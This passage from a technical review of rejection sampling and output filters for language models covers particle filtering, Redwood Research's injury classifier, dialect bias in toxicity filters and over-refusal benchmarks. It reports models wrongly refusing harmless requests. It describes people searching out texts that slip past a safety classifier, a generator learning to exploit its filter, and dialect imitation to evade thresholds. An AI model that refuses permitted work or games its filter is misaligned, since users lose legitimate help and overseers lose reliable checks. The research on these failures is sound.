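| Text containing "amazing" | 0.23% | 41.6% | 435 → 2.4 |
| Story with a positive ending | 0.5% | 30.6% | 200 → 3.3 |

GUARD delivers only outputs that pass its filter, and these stayed close to q. The prompted model's outputs did not stay close to q, even after the same filter. They mostly put "amazing" near the start, whereas in samples from q it could appear almost anywhere. The prompted stories also turned cheerful too early, and in both experiments the prompted outputs were too similar to one another.

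GUARD reduces the total work only if it saves more draws than its training used. For the "amazing" task, Kim and colleagues allowed 800,000 training samples. Each delivered text then takes about 430 fewer draws, so GUARD makes up for the training after roughly 1,850 texts, if we count only the sampling. It saves few draws when most outputs would pass anyway.

Kim and colleagues suggest using GUARD to enforce safety policies, but they did not test this in their experiments. If a filter accepts some harmful outputs, training a model on the outputs it accepts may even make those harmful ones more common.

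### Rejecting single tokens

GUARD needs new training for each filter. Other methods leave the model unchanged and reject parts of an output before it is finished. Lipkin and colleagues do this one token at a time with adaptive weighted rejection sampling.

Blocking tokens that break a rule usually means checking every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, at every step. Lipkin and colleagues instead draw one token and check only that one. If it breaks the rule, they remove it and draw again from the rest. This gives exactly the same distribution for the next token as blocking does. In a test on matching text patterns, their method was about 50 times faster and typically checked only two or three tokens per step.

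So far, this method has the same flaw as blocking, because A would still begin 90% of the outputs. To correct this, the program needs the share of the next token's probability that falls on tokens the rule allows. In the A/B example, this share is 1% after A and 90% after B. A low share means the model would rarely have continued acceptably from that point.

Computing the share exactly would mean checking the whole vocabulary again, so Lipkin and colleagues estimate it. After accepting a token, the program keeps drawing until it finds another acceptable one, which may be the same token again. The estimate is

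(1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

where ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first acceptance, and n is the number of rejections in both rounds. A single estimate can be far off, but the average over many runs is exactly right.

In particle filtering, also known as sequential Monte Carlo, the program writes several texts, called particles, in parallel. At every step, it multiplies each text's weight by that text's estimated share. It occasionally drops texts with low weights and copies those with high weights.

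If nine of ten particles begin with A and one begins with B, each of the nine has a weight of 0.01 and the other has 0.9. A then has 0.09 of a total weight of 0.99, which is the correct 9.1%. But there is a 35% chance that none of the ten particles begins with B, and then the output must begin with A. Even with exact weights, about 61% of outputs begin with A when there are five particles, 39% when there are ten and 11% when there are fifty. The method is exact for each token, but only approximate for whole texts unless there are many particles.

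Lipkin and colleagues compared five particles with drawing ten complete texts and discarding the invalid ones:

| Task | Accuracy, discarding complete texts | Accuracy, particles | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a goal in a planning language | 20.5% | 52.8% | 4.6 → 2.6 |
| Data in a required format (JSON) | 84.5% | 90.3% | 6.2 → 10.5 |
| Database queries | 60.0% | 60.8% | 2.8 → 5.3 |

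The advantage was largest for the planning language, where the unconstrained model was right only 3.2% of the time. For database queries, the particle method took nearly twice as long, and the difference in accuracy was within the margin of error.

The method needs a yes-or-no check that works on unfinished text and rejects a token only if no acceptable text could follow. A list of banned words meets this condition, because later words cannot remove one that is already there. A toxicity classifier for complete outputs does not meet it, because unfinished text may contain an insult that is condemned later in the sentence, and rejecting it early would remove acceptable text.

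### Particle filtering with imperfect scores

Particle filtering can also use a graded score for unfinished text, called a process reward model. The score should estimate the average final reward the text would get if the original model finished it from that point. For a filter, this average is the chance that the finished text will pass. φ itself is not enough, because an unfinished text can have a low toxicity score and still be likely to end in an insult.

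Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, analyse what happens when these estimates are wrong. With perfect estimates, steering a single text token by token, as FUDGE does, is exact. With imperfect ones, small errors can build up as the text gets longer. Particle filtering keeps the damage within limits if two conditions hold:

- No single step multiplies the expected reward by more than a constant C. In the A/B example C is 100, because an acceptable word after A raises the chance of passing from 1% to 100%.
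- At every step, the distribution that the estimates imply stays reasonably close to the true one. A constant D bounds the distance, measured by the chi-squared divergence, which is zero for perfect estimates.

With N particles and H steps, the error is then at most

H · √(C(D + 1)/N)

The error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the actual and ideal distributions assign to the same set of outputs. Quadrupling the number of particles halves the bound, and a text twice as long needs four times as many particles to keep the same bound. With perfect estimates, 100 steps and C = 2, a bound of 0.1 requires two million particles. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since the bound is only an upper limit on the error.

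However, Golowich and colleagues prove that if the estimates are off by even a constant factor, any particle method that cannot look ahead needs more particles for longer texts. Standard particle filtering needs more particles as texts get longer even with perfect estimates, because it rescales the weights of all the particles together, so they interfere with one another. A variant that accepts or rejects each extension separately avoids this second problem.

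The theory predicted sampling errors well in a test with a small language model, where Golowich and colleagues knew the ideal distribution. On most problems in a standard mathematics set, particle filtering with 32 particles did at least as well as best-of-n with 32 samples. But the theory did not predict success at mathematics, where less accurate estimates often went with more correct answers. Golowich and colleagues suspect that the harsher scores removed more wrong solutions, but also some kinds of right ones. This is acceptable when any correct answer will do, but it is a problem for a developer who wants to remove only the model's toxic outputs.

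### Rejecting steps with a limit on retries

A system can reject one reasoning step at a time, a unit between a single token and a whole output. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, train a small add-on that scores each new step a model writes, up to 2,048 tokens long. If the score is too low, the system discards the step and draws another from the same point. It makes up to eight attempts at each step and, if all eight fail, keeps the one with the highest score. After twelve rejections in one solution, it accepts every later step unchecked.

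The score has to pick out steps that make a correct final answer less likely. Xiong and colleagues estimate the chance of a correct answer from the share of sampled continuations that reach it. The effect of one step is usually too small to measure. With 16 continuations before and after a step, they could detect a change in only 2.3% to 24.0% of cases, depending on the model. They therefore compare the chance of success at each point with its value at the start of the solution. They train the add-on to reject the first step at which that chance has clearly fallen below a set fraction of its starting value. They leave out later steps, which may be good but follow from an earlier mistake.

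Across five sets of competition problems, the method raised the average accuracy of three models by 5.4 to 10.1 percentage points and the number of tokens they generated by 21% to 40%. For Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 64.6%. Taking the most common answer from eight complete solutions gave 62.4% and used about eight times the original number of tokens. Rejecting steps at random did not improve this model's accuracy, so its gain came from choosing the right steps to reject.

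Step-level rejection loses both the guarantee and the exact distribution. Suppose a system with the same limits treats each word in the A/B example as a step, and rejects any word after which the chance of passing is below one half. It will reject A every time. With unlimited retries, no output would begin with A, although one in eleven should. With eight attempts, there is a 43% chance that all of them are A, and the system then has to keep A. Most of those outputs break the rule because they use up the remaining retries without finding an acceptable second word. The system would still need to check the finished output and have a fallback to keep them from users.

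## A story generator filtered for injuries

In 2022 the AI safety group Redwood Research tested the simplest kind of rejection, drawing complete outputs until one passes, with an unusually strict filter. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A classifier scored whether anyone got hurt in the new sentence, and the system kept drawing until a sentence scored low enough. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues report in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* that the filter cut the share of sentences with an injury from 2.4% to about 0.002%. Readers liked the filtered sentences almost as much as the unfiltered ones.

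The group wanted to learn how to stop a powerful AI system from ever doing something catastrophic. It used injuries as a stand-in because ordinary people could recognise them and a small model could mostly handle them. It assumed that checking every output for a real catastrophe would be too slow, perhaps because a person has to do it. The classifier is a quick substitute for that check, and its estimated probability of an injury serves as φ.

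### The stories and the labels

The team generated stories with GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that they trained further on the start of a 300-gigabyte archive of fan fiction. The files were in alphabetical order, so the model learned mostly from stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. *Redwood Research's current project* (Shlegeris, 2021) mentions that when a prompt asked for the narrator's name, the model answered "Alex" about 70% of the time.

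More than 100 people labelled the data, though 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Each snippet they labelled was a prompt and the sentence that followed it. A snippet counted as injurious if, on the most natural reading, a living person or animal was newly injured in the last sentence, or that sentence showed that an earlier injury was worse than the prompt suggested. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. Damage to robots and skeletons did not count, and labellers had to ask about less clear cases, such as vampires and the Terminator.

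The team trained the classifier on 166,210 snippets. They chose prompts that were likely to turn violent, which raised the share of injurious snippets to 10%. Labellers could answer "unsure", and the team treated those answers as injuries to make the classifier cautious.

For the test set, the team used random prompts instead. Two people labelled each of 100,033 snippets, and a third settled the 391 disagreements. There were 2,447 injurious snippets, or 2.4%.

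### Choosing the threshold by simulation

The team wanted the lowest threshold that left the writing's quality nearly unchanged. It measured quality by showing people a filtered and an unfiltered sentence for the same prompt and asking which was better. Ties counted as half a win, so a score of 50% means filtering did not lower quality.

Testing every candidate threshold this way would have required new human judgments each time. Ziegler and colleagues simulated the filter instead:

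1. For each prompt, draw between 4 and 100 pairs of sentences from the unfiltered generator.
2. Ask people which sentence in each pair is better.
3. Choose a classifier and a threshold, and keep only the sentences that would pass.
4. Work out how often those sentences won their comparisons, and average over the prompts.

Testing a new threshold requires only steps 3 and 4, which take a computer moments. The simulation works because rejecting some outputs doesn't change the relative probabilities of the rest. The unfiltered sentences that pass are therefore fair samples of what the filtered system would write.

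A prompt scored zero if none of its sentences passed. To keep this from happening by bad luck, the team drew more pairs for risky prompts. A prompt where one sentence in ten passed a very strict threshold got 22 pairs.

The team then chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for quality stayed above 48%. With the final classifier, this meant the system rejected any sentence rated more than 0.18% likely to contain an injury.

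### What the filter rejected

At this threshold the final classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious test snippets and rejected 24.5% of the harmless ones. It rejected roughly a quarter of all random snippets, and because injuries were rare, about nine in ten of those were harmless.

In use, the system rejected 50–60% of the sentences it drew, about twice the share for random snippets. The share is higher because the system redraws after each rejection, so risky prompts get more draws. Suppose 90% of prompts produce an acceptable sentence 80% of the time, and the other 10%, the risky ones, do so only 10% of the time. With one draw per prompt, the filter rejects 27% of the sentences. If the system instead draws until a sentence passes, it needs 2.1 draws per prompt on average and rejects 53% of them, with nearly half of all draws going to the risky prompts.

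If the classifier rejected 100 draws for a prompt, the system returned nothing. With the final classifier, this happened for 13 of 5,000 prompts, including one that ended with a character feeling a searing pain and another that ended with a character motionless after a gunshot. Other versions of the classifier rejected every draw for a potion recipe or an encyclopaedia-style passage on eye colour.

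On those 5,000 prompts, the filtered sentence won 49.4% of the comparisons, give or take 0.7 points. If the unfiltered sentence would also have passed the filter, the team recorded a tie without asking anyone. This is fair, because both sentences then come from the same distribution and neither is more likely to win. About three quarters of the comparisons were automatic ties, so the filtered sentence must have won about 48% of the rest for the average to come out at 49.4%. When the filter rejected a sentence, the replacement was therefore only slightly worse on average.

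### Why so strict a filter cost so little

A story can continue in many acceptable ways. If the filter wrongly rejects 25 of 100 equally good next sentences, the system draws from the other 75 and the reader loses nothing. Redrawing won't help, though, when a question has only one right answer and the filter wrongly rejects it.

In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan (2022) contrasted storytelling with winning a game of Go, and Ziegler agreed that the freedom of storytelling had made it easier to keep the quality up. He guessed that such a cautious filter would significantly hurt performance on narrower tasks.

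The test was also easy in other ways. Shlegeris notes that fewer than 1% of random fan-fiction excerpts are at all likely to continue with an injury, so average quality mostly reflects prompts for which a harmless continuation is easy to find. He suggests that excerpts the original author followed with an injury would make a harder test. The generator's writing was also weak, and Ziegler acknowledges that a low starting quality may have been easier to maintain.

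People also judged only one sentence at a time. Ziegler expected that a whole story written this way would eventually become boring. A single sentence about a fight may read well even if no blow lands, but avoiding injuries throughout a story limits the plot.

### Measuring a failure rate of two in 100,000

The rate of injuries among accepted test snippets can understate how often the filtered system still produces one. The final classifier accepted about 73,700 test snippets, of which 2 were injurious, or 2.7 in 100,000. The test set has one sentence per prompt, but the running system draws more often for risky prompts, and each extra draw is another chance for the classifier to accept an injurious snippet.

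Ziegler and colleagues therefore give each accepted snippet a weight w = 1/a, where a is the share of 100 further sentences for the same prompt that the classifier accepts. If one sentence in twenty passes, the weight is 20, because the system would need 20 draws on average. The estimated failure rate is

F = Σ w·c / Σ w

where both sums run over the accepted snippets, and c is 1 if the snippet is injurious and 0 if not. For the final classifier, F was 2.2 in 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 5.6.

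The true rate could be much higher. The weights add up to roughly the number of test snippets, about 100,000, so the two misses must have had a combined weight of only about 2.2. Both came from prompts where nearly everything passes. One more miss, on a prompt where only one sentence in a hundred passes, would have raised the estimate more than fortyfold, to about 100 in 100,000. Ziegler and colleagues think their sample probably lacked a few such misses. The confidence interval does not properly account for this, because they calculated it by resampling the same snippets, which cannot produce a kind of miss that was never in the data.

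The labels add more uncertainty. Both misses were debatable. In one, a character tells Logan that he didn't look so good last time, which could mean he was hurt or drunk. The other mentions someone's past life, which implies a death. Without these two, the estimate would have been zero. An injury that the labellers and the classifier all overlooked would not appear in the count, and a handful of such cases among 100,000 snippets would change the result completely.

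The team could not tell its classifiers apart by random sampling because they missed so few injurious snippets. Of the four it tested, three missed 2 and one missed 3. A classifier that averages 2.5 misses per test set will miss between 0 and 5 on about 96% of test sets, so a difference of one could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 3 in 100,000 from a rate half as high, the team would need about 1.6 million labelled snippets for each classifier. Redwood estimated that labelling 30,000 snippets cost about $10,000, so labelling 1.6 million would cost more than $500,000 per classifier.

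Labeling only the snippets that barely pass the filter finds misses with fewer labels. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, a snippet with a 0.9% chance of an injury is nine times as likely to be a miss as one with a 0.1% chance. Shlegeris writes that this method definitely works, but he thinks other shortcuts are limited because anything else that helps find likely misses, such as a second classifier that disagrees with the first, could also be added to the filter. The filter would then catch those misses and leave only the ones that the shortcut cannot find.

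He gives an example that applies to any system that redraws after a rejection. If the classifier has rejected 99 sentences for a prompt and accepts the hundredth, it may be unusually likely to be wrong about that one. The filter could therefore become stricter with every rejection.

### What searching for misses achieved

Redwood also had people search for injuries that the classifier would accept, then trained the classifier on what they found, a method called adversarial training. To keep the comparison fair, the team kept the training set the same size by replacing 18,910 ordinary snippets with ones from the search.

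Afterwards, people took about twice as long to find a miss. The time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without one.

The failure rate on ordinary samples did not measurably improve. The estimate went from 3.0 to 2.2 in 100,000, well within the margin of error. Lack of data probably doesn't fully explain this, because Ziegler and colleagues also compared the classifiers at looser thresholds, where misses are more common, and still found no clear difference. The snippets from the search looked very different from what the generator normally wrote, so training on them may have helped little with ordinary text.

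A filter can therefore fail rarely on ordinary text and still give weak protection against people who want to get something past it. At a rate of 2.2 in 100,000, random sampling would turn up about one failure in every 45,000 outputs, but someone who looked for a failure on purpose and could write the text themselves found one in less than an hour.

### The team's own verdict

In September 2022 Ziegler, under the username dmz, published a retrospective titled *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). He wrote that the team had fallen well short of its goal, a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. He also regretted that the project's first announcement had been too positive in tone. Random sampling still turned up failures, including blatant ones when people searched deliberately. In about 40 minutes, a colleague found a text in which a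 character dies instantly, but the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, below the threshold.

Follow-up tests suggested that the classifier had learned little from adversarial training. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it would have accepted more than 99% of held-out examples from the search, although most of them described injuries. Much of the filter's success on ordinary text must therefore have come from its very low threshold. Ziegler suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the search examples, which would make misses in that style harder to find without making the filter safer in general.

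Ziegler did not conclude that adversarial training fails, because the team had made several choices it would now change. Most of the examples were borderline, and the team had updated the classifier only once during the final round of collecting them. The definition of injury was also so broad that a small model could miss an injury because it didn't understand the sentence. In the interview with Filan, he recommended defining the real failure narrowly and training the filter to reject a wider category around it, so that mistakes near the edge of the wider category would do no harm.

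### Filtering or retraining the generator

Redwood originally planned to retrain the generator as a second step, using the classifier's score as the reward. The retrained model would then write acceptable sentences without a filter, which would avoid the extra draws.

By the time the team announced its results in 2022, it had decided that the retraining step was not very important. The step would mainly save computation, and the team thought it could get most of that saving more easily by training the generator with standard methods until 99.9% of its outputs passed, then filtering out the rest. If the classifier shared most of its network with the generator, scoring would take almost no extra computation, and redrawing rejected outputs would add only about 0.1%. The team never built this system, and later said it no longer fully stood by this reasoning.

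The retrospective favours a retrained generator, but mainly for research reasons. The team cared most about harm that only a capable model can do. A generator needs some knowledge of injuries to describe one vividly, whereas a weak classifier fails because it misinterprets a sentence.

For someone who just wants a good filtered system, the combined design is close to GUARD, and its acceptance rate can be just as misleading, because a generator that ended every scene with someone falling asleep would pass nearly every time. Training can also teach a generator to exploit its filter's mistakes, which is one reason *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) uses rewards that discourage borderline outputs.

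### Whether later work has repeated the result

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Redwood's test on an open-ended task, with people comparing filtered and unfiltered text. The closest work steers the model during generation, and some of it shows a clearer loss of quality. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) describes a steering method for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing it word by word. On prompts that tend to bring out harmful text, steering cut the unsafe share of one such model's continuations from 38.6% to 29.4%. On harmless prompts, the steered model's score on an automatic measure of quality stayed below the unsteered model's.

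Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, come closer to Redwood's approach because they use a hard threshold. Before the model picks each token, a classifier estimates for every candidate the probability that the finished text will be safe, and the program removes candidates that score below a threshold c. They report a better balance of safety, helpfulness and similarity to the original model than other steering methods.

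They also prove a limit on needless interference. If the estimated probabilities were exact, the share of safe outputs that the filter would disturb would be at most

c/(1 − c) · E[(1 − p)/p]

where p is the probability that the original model answers a prompt safely, and E is the average over prompts that led to safe outputs. If p were 97.6% for every prompt, as it was on average in Redwood's test, the limit would be 2.5% for c = 0.5 and 22% for c = 0.9. With a threshold as strict as Redwood's, c = 0.9982, it would exceed 100% and guarantee nothing. Since real estimates are not exact, Einbinder and colleagues instead set c using a separate collection of safe outputs.

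The formula counts how many safe outputs change, whether or not they get worse. Redwood's filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. That would look like a serious failure by this measure, but readers hardly preferred the originals.

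## Toxicity filters and the dialects they reject

Redwood's readers lost little from false positives because another sentence usually did just as well. Drawing another sample helps less when the false positives are concentrated in one kind of text. If a filter rejects most sentences in a dialect, the replacement will probably be in a different dialect. Jones and colleagues based their warning about this on *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), which tested four ways of making a model less toxic, only one of which rejects samples.

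### How a classifier learns the wrong signs

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled, and training strengthens any feature that helps predict the label. Xu and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear more often in toxic comments than in others. Annotators who don't know African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, also tend to label harmless AAE comments as toxic.

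Suppose 10% of the training comments are toxic, and the word "gay" appears in 2% of those and 0.5% of the rest. The word then multiplies the odds of toxicity by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, so a classifier with no other information would put the probability at 31% instead of 10%. That estimate is correct on average for training comments containing the word, but far too high for a language model's description of a gay couple's wedding.

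Having too few examples of a dialect can cause the same problem even if the labels are right. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) trained a filter for image-generator prompts only on standard American English. Its false-positive rates on five other dialects differed from its rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points, though the gap varied a lot between training runs.

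### Four ways of detoxifying GPT-2

Xu and colleagues applied these methods to a medium-sized version of GPT-2:

| Method | Kind | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| DAPT | Retraining | Trains the model further on non-toxic comments |
| PPLM | Steering | Adjusts the model's activations using a toxicity classifier |
| GeDi | Steering | Reweights each next token using a second model |
| Filtering | Rejecting | Draws ten outputs and keeps the one with the lowest toxicity score |

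They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets in AAE, equivalents of those tweets in what the paper calls White-Aligned English (WAE), and harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the WAE tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on WAE. With GeDi at high strength, it was almost 400 times as high.

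These figures are about steering. Xu and colleagues left filtering out of the perplexity test because it changes only which outputs reach users, not the model's probabilities.

The evidence on rejection comes from a smaller test, in which each method continued the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 WAE tweets and crowdworkers compared the results with the original GPT-2's. All four methods reduced toxicity, although filtering did poorly because GPT-2 rarely continued a toxic prompt harmlessly. For every method, continuations of AAE prompts were worse than continuations of WAE prompts and were especially likely to change the subject. Rejection therefore does the same kind of harm as steering and retraining, as expected when all of them learn from the same biased labels.

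Keeping only the least toxic-scoring of ten replies is also harsher on a dialect than using a threshold. Suppose half of a model's possible replies to a prompt are in African American English (AAE), all of them are harmless, and the classifier scores every AAE reply as slightly more toxic than every other reply. Best-of-ten returns an AAE reply only if all ten draws are in AAE, which happens about once in a thousand tries. A filter with a threshold above all these scores would accept every reply, so half would still be in AAE.

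### A filter that stops at the first good sample

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested a method closer to ordinary screening. Their filter sampled up to four continuations and returned the first one with a toxicity score below 0.01. If none passed, it returned the lowest-scoring one. They scored the output with Perspective, a different classifier from the one in the filter.

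With the original 1.4-billion-parameter model, 44% of harmless prompts led to at least one toxic continuation out of 25. Rejecting outputs with the filter cut this to 5%, compared with 25% for PPLM and 17% for a new model trained on only the least toxic 22% of the data. People found the filtered text as grammatical and easy to understand as the original model's.

A high Perspective score was weaker evidence of toxicity once a method had removed most of the toxic text. After the strongest interventions, human raters found that most continuations scoring above 0.75 were not toxic. Perspective gave 0.90 to a description of a Belgian-style beer and 0.95 to an advertisement for double-bass lessons. This is a base-rate problem, because few toxic texts were left to receive high scores.

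Many of the false positives mentioned minorities. For the model trained on the least toxic data, 30.2% of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% for the original model. A developer who tightened the filter further to remove these remaining high scores would mostly remove harmless text, much of it about gay people.

Dialect had a similar effect on the scores. When Welbl and colleagues gave the original model tweets to continue, 72% of the tweets in African American English (AAE) led to at least one continuation in 25 that Perspective scored as toxic, compared with 59% of the tweets in White-aligned English (WAE). Human raters judged about 100 continuations for each dialect and gave them almost the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the gap therefore probably came from Perspective's scoring rather than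 from a difference in toxicity.

#### Why perplexity can miss a biased filter

Had Xu and colleagues included filtering in their perplexity test, it might still have looked harmless. Suppose a filter accepts certain texts with only a small probability ε. Their new probability is ε·p/Z, where p is the original probability and Z the overall acceptance rate. Since Z is at most 1, the new probability is at least ε·p. For a text of n tokens, the loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, therefore increases by at most

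−ln(ε)/n

A filter that accepts only one in a hundred million texts about women hides almost all of them from users, yet it raises the perplexity of a 100-token text about a woman by at most 20%. Welbl and colleagues conclude that a large increase in perplexity can reveal bias, but a small one doesn't show that the filter is fair. Measuring how often the filter rejects harmless text from each group is a better test.

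### Two groups with equal toxicity

Suppose a model writes 90,000 outputs in standard English and 10,000 in a dialect. In both groups, 2% are toxic and the filter catches 90% of those. But it rejects 3% of the harmless outputs in standard English and 12% of those in the dialect.

| | Standard English | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Toxic, rejected | 1,620 | 180 |
| Harmless, rejected | 2,646 | 1,176 |
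| Accepted | 85,734 | 8,644 |
| Share of rejections that are toxic | 38% | 13% |

The dialect makes up 10% of the text the model writes and 31% of the harmless text the filter rejects. It still makes up 9.2% of the accepted text, so a developer who looked only at that text would see little wrong.

Users experience a larger difference because errors add up over a conversation. If errors are independent, the filter has a 46% chance of rejecting at least one of 20 harmless replies in standard English and a 92% chance in the dialect.

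If the model always answers dialect users in their dialect, redrawing rejected answers restores the dialect's 10% share, but their answers take an average of 1.16 tries each instead of 1.05. If the model sometimes answers them in standard English, redrawing favours the standard English answers. Likewise, a filter that reacts to the word "gay" favours answers that avoid the subject.

### What current filters get wrong

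*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial filters in 2024, and some still made very large errors. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 test sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

Recent language models used as classifiers seem to handle identity words better. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current models on 421 sentence templates, each filled in turn with the names of seven groups. When only the group's name changed, differences in false positives largely disappeared. The clearest remaining bias was in false negatives. One model missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical statements about other groups.

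That test did not cover dialect, where the results are more mixed. Kim, Choi and Kim translated 2,400 harmless image prompts into five dialects with GPT-5.4 and gave them to three existing filters. These were the false-positive rates:

| Prompts written in | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI's moderation service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| African American English | 32.4% | 8.1% | 0.1% |
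| Chicano English | 43.8% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 6.5% | 0.2% |

NSFW-T scored one prompt about a boy on a skateboard at 0.05 in standard English and 0.92 in African American English (AAE). A version with typing errors scored 0.04, so unusual spelling alone does not explain the difference. OpenAI's service rarely flagged harmless prompts in any dialect, but it flagged only 30% of harmful prompts in standard English and 25% in Jamaican English. Machine translation may exaggerate a dialect or get it wrong, so the rates for real speakers could differ.

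In other languages, missing harmful text can be a larger problem than rejecting safe text. *TWGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 2.6% of safe Taiwanese texts and missed 43.6% of unsafe ones, many of which relied on local slang or indirect phrasing.

A chatbot's outputs may contain little dialect for a filter to reject. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) finds that six language models preferred standard English continuations even after text in African American English. But if φ takes the prompt into account, as it should, a user's dialect could still raise the score of a reply in standard English.

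People sometimes disagree about whether a rejection is an error. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested filters on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities also use among themselves in pride or affection. The moderation model WildGuard flagged every post that annotators from those communities considered reclaimed. Flagging a person's own post this way is a serious false positive. However, Welbl and colleagues think a language model generally shouldn't use reclaimed slurs, because it has no identity and so belongs to no such community. The same score could therefore be suitable for filtering a chatbot's outputs but not posts on a social network.

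### Harmless requests that models refuse

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a model can make the same kind of error without a separate filter by refusing a harmless request. This is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program but contains words that often appear in violent requests.

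Benchmarks such as OR-Bench measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *AOR-Bench* (2026) does this for models that accept audio and reports refusal rates of 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni and 45.4% for MiMo-V2-Omni. A typical user would see a much lower rate, since the benchmark consists of difficult cases. Adding a written description of the background lowered the average rate for every model, which suggests that missing context caused some of the refusals.

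Over-refusal is not always worst in the languages with the least training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) finds that models refused an average of 9.8% of harmless requests in these languages, and that answering harmful requests was the larger problem.

*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) observes that when a model wrongly refuses, tokens that would begin a real answer are still among its candidates for the next token. The paper's steering method makes those tokens more likely when a refusal seems unwarranted. Across five datasets, it cut refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% on average, while refusals of malicious ones rose by 0.13%. A system could also sample another response after a refusal, but it would need a way to tell wrongful refusals from justified ones.

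### Repairing a biased filter

#### Separate thresholds

One remedy is a higher threshold for the dialect that the filter flags too often. A formula that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes from Chouldechova (2017) shows when equal treatment is possible:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false-positive rate, p is the share of texts that are toxic, PPV is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, and FNR is the share of toxic texts the filter misses. If p differs between two groups, a filter with the same PPV and FNR for both must have a different FPR for each. In the two-group example p is the same, so the formula allows all the error rates to match, and the inequality comes entirely from the classifier.

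Separate thresholds for each dialect work well if the classifier simply scores a dialect's text too high, but badly if it is worse at telling harmful from harmless text in that dialect. NSFW-T seems to have the first problem with AAE and the second with Chicano English. Suppose its scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width. Raising the AAE threshold until the false-positive rate fell to 15.6%, the rate in standard English, would leave the filter catching about 73% of harmful AAE prompts, close to its 72% in standard English. Matching that false-positive rate in Chicano English would cut the share of harmful prompts it catches from 76% to about 44%.

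The system would also have to guess each writer's dialect, and people could get harmful text past the filter by imitating the dialect with the higher threshold.

#### Better classifiers

Training on more dialects has the best measured results. When Kim, Choi and Kim used equal amounts of data from all six varieties of English, the 11.5-point gap disappeared. Even 1% of dialect data kept the gap below 0.2 points. But the test prompts came from the same machine translation as the training prompts, and real speakers' writing varies more.

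The approach can also work across languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) trained a separate classifier for each of ten South Asian languages. The classifiers were between 83.6% and 85.1% accurate on user prompts, compared with 86.4% for English.

Changing a filter's written instructions takes fewer resources but is less precise. ShieldGemma's policy is part of its prompt, so Chance and Chang added an instruction that reclaimed language was not a violation. The estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for hateful ones. ShieldGemma correctly classified more reclaimed uses, but was also more likely to miss real abuse.

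#### Steering instead of rejecting

Steering can carry the same bias. Kim, Choi and Kim tested PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety instruction to an image prompt. When the prompts were harmless, PromptGuard made 20% of images drift markedly from the request in standard English and 50% in Chicano English. A method that steers the image itself caused such drift in fewer than 1% of images in every dialect. But by one automatic measure, it left about 85% of harmful images harmful in standard English, compared with 7% for PromptGuard, so it may seem fair partly because it intervenes little.

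#### Human review and appeals

Human reviewers can correct a filter's mistakes only if they see them. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues describe systems that send a person only the texts with scores near the threshold. A reviewer in such a system would probably never see the skateboard prompt that scored 0.92. Reviewing every rejection would catch such errors, but in the two-group example that means reading 5,622 texts for every 100,000 the model writes.

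Appeals suit social networks better than chatbots, because people know what they wrote in a deleted post but normally never see a chatbot's rejected answer. Reviewers who don't know a dialect may also repeat the annotators' mistakes. None of the studies above measured how many wrongful rejections an appeal would reverse.

#### Rewriting

A system can also rewrite a high-scoring text instead of discarding it. *SHARD* (2026) sets out rules for turning harmful requests into acceptable ones, for example by replacing a request for a discriminatory joke with neutral, respectful language. Rewriting can preserve the rest of an answer that has one bad sentence. But if the original was harmless, rewriting it to lower its score may remove the dialect or the mention of a minority that raised the score. The effect would be much like rejecting the text, but the user would be less likely to notice.

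## Outputs that pass the filter without being good

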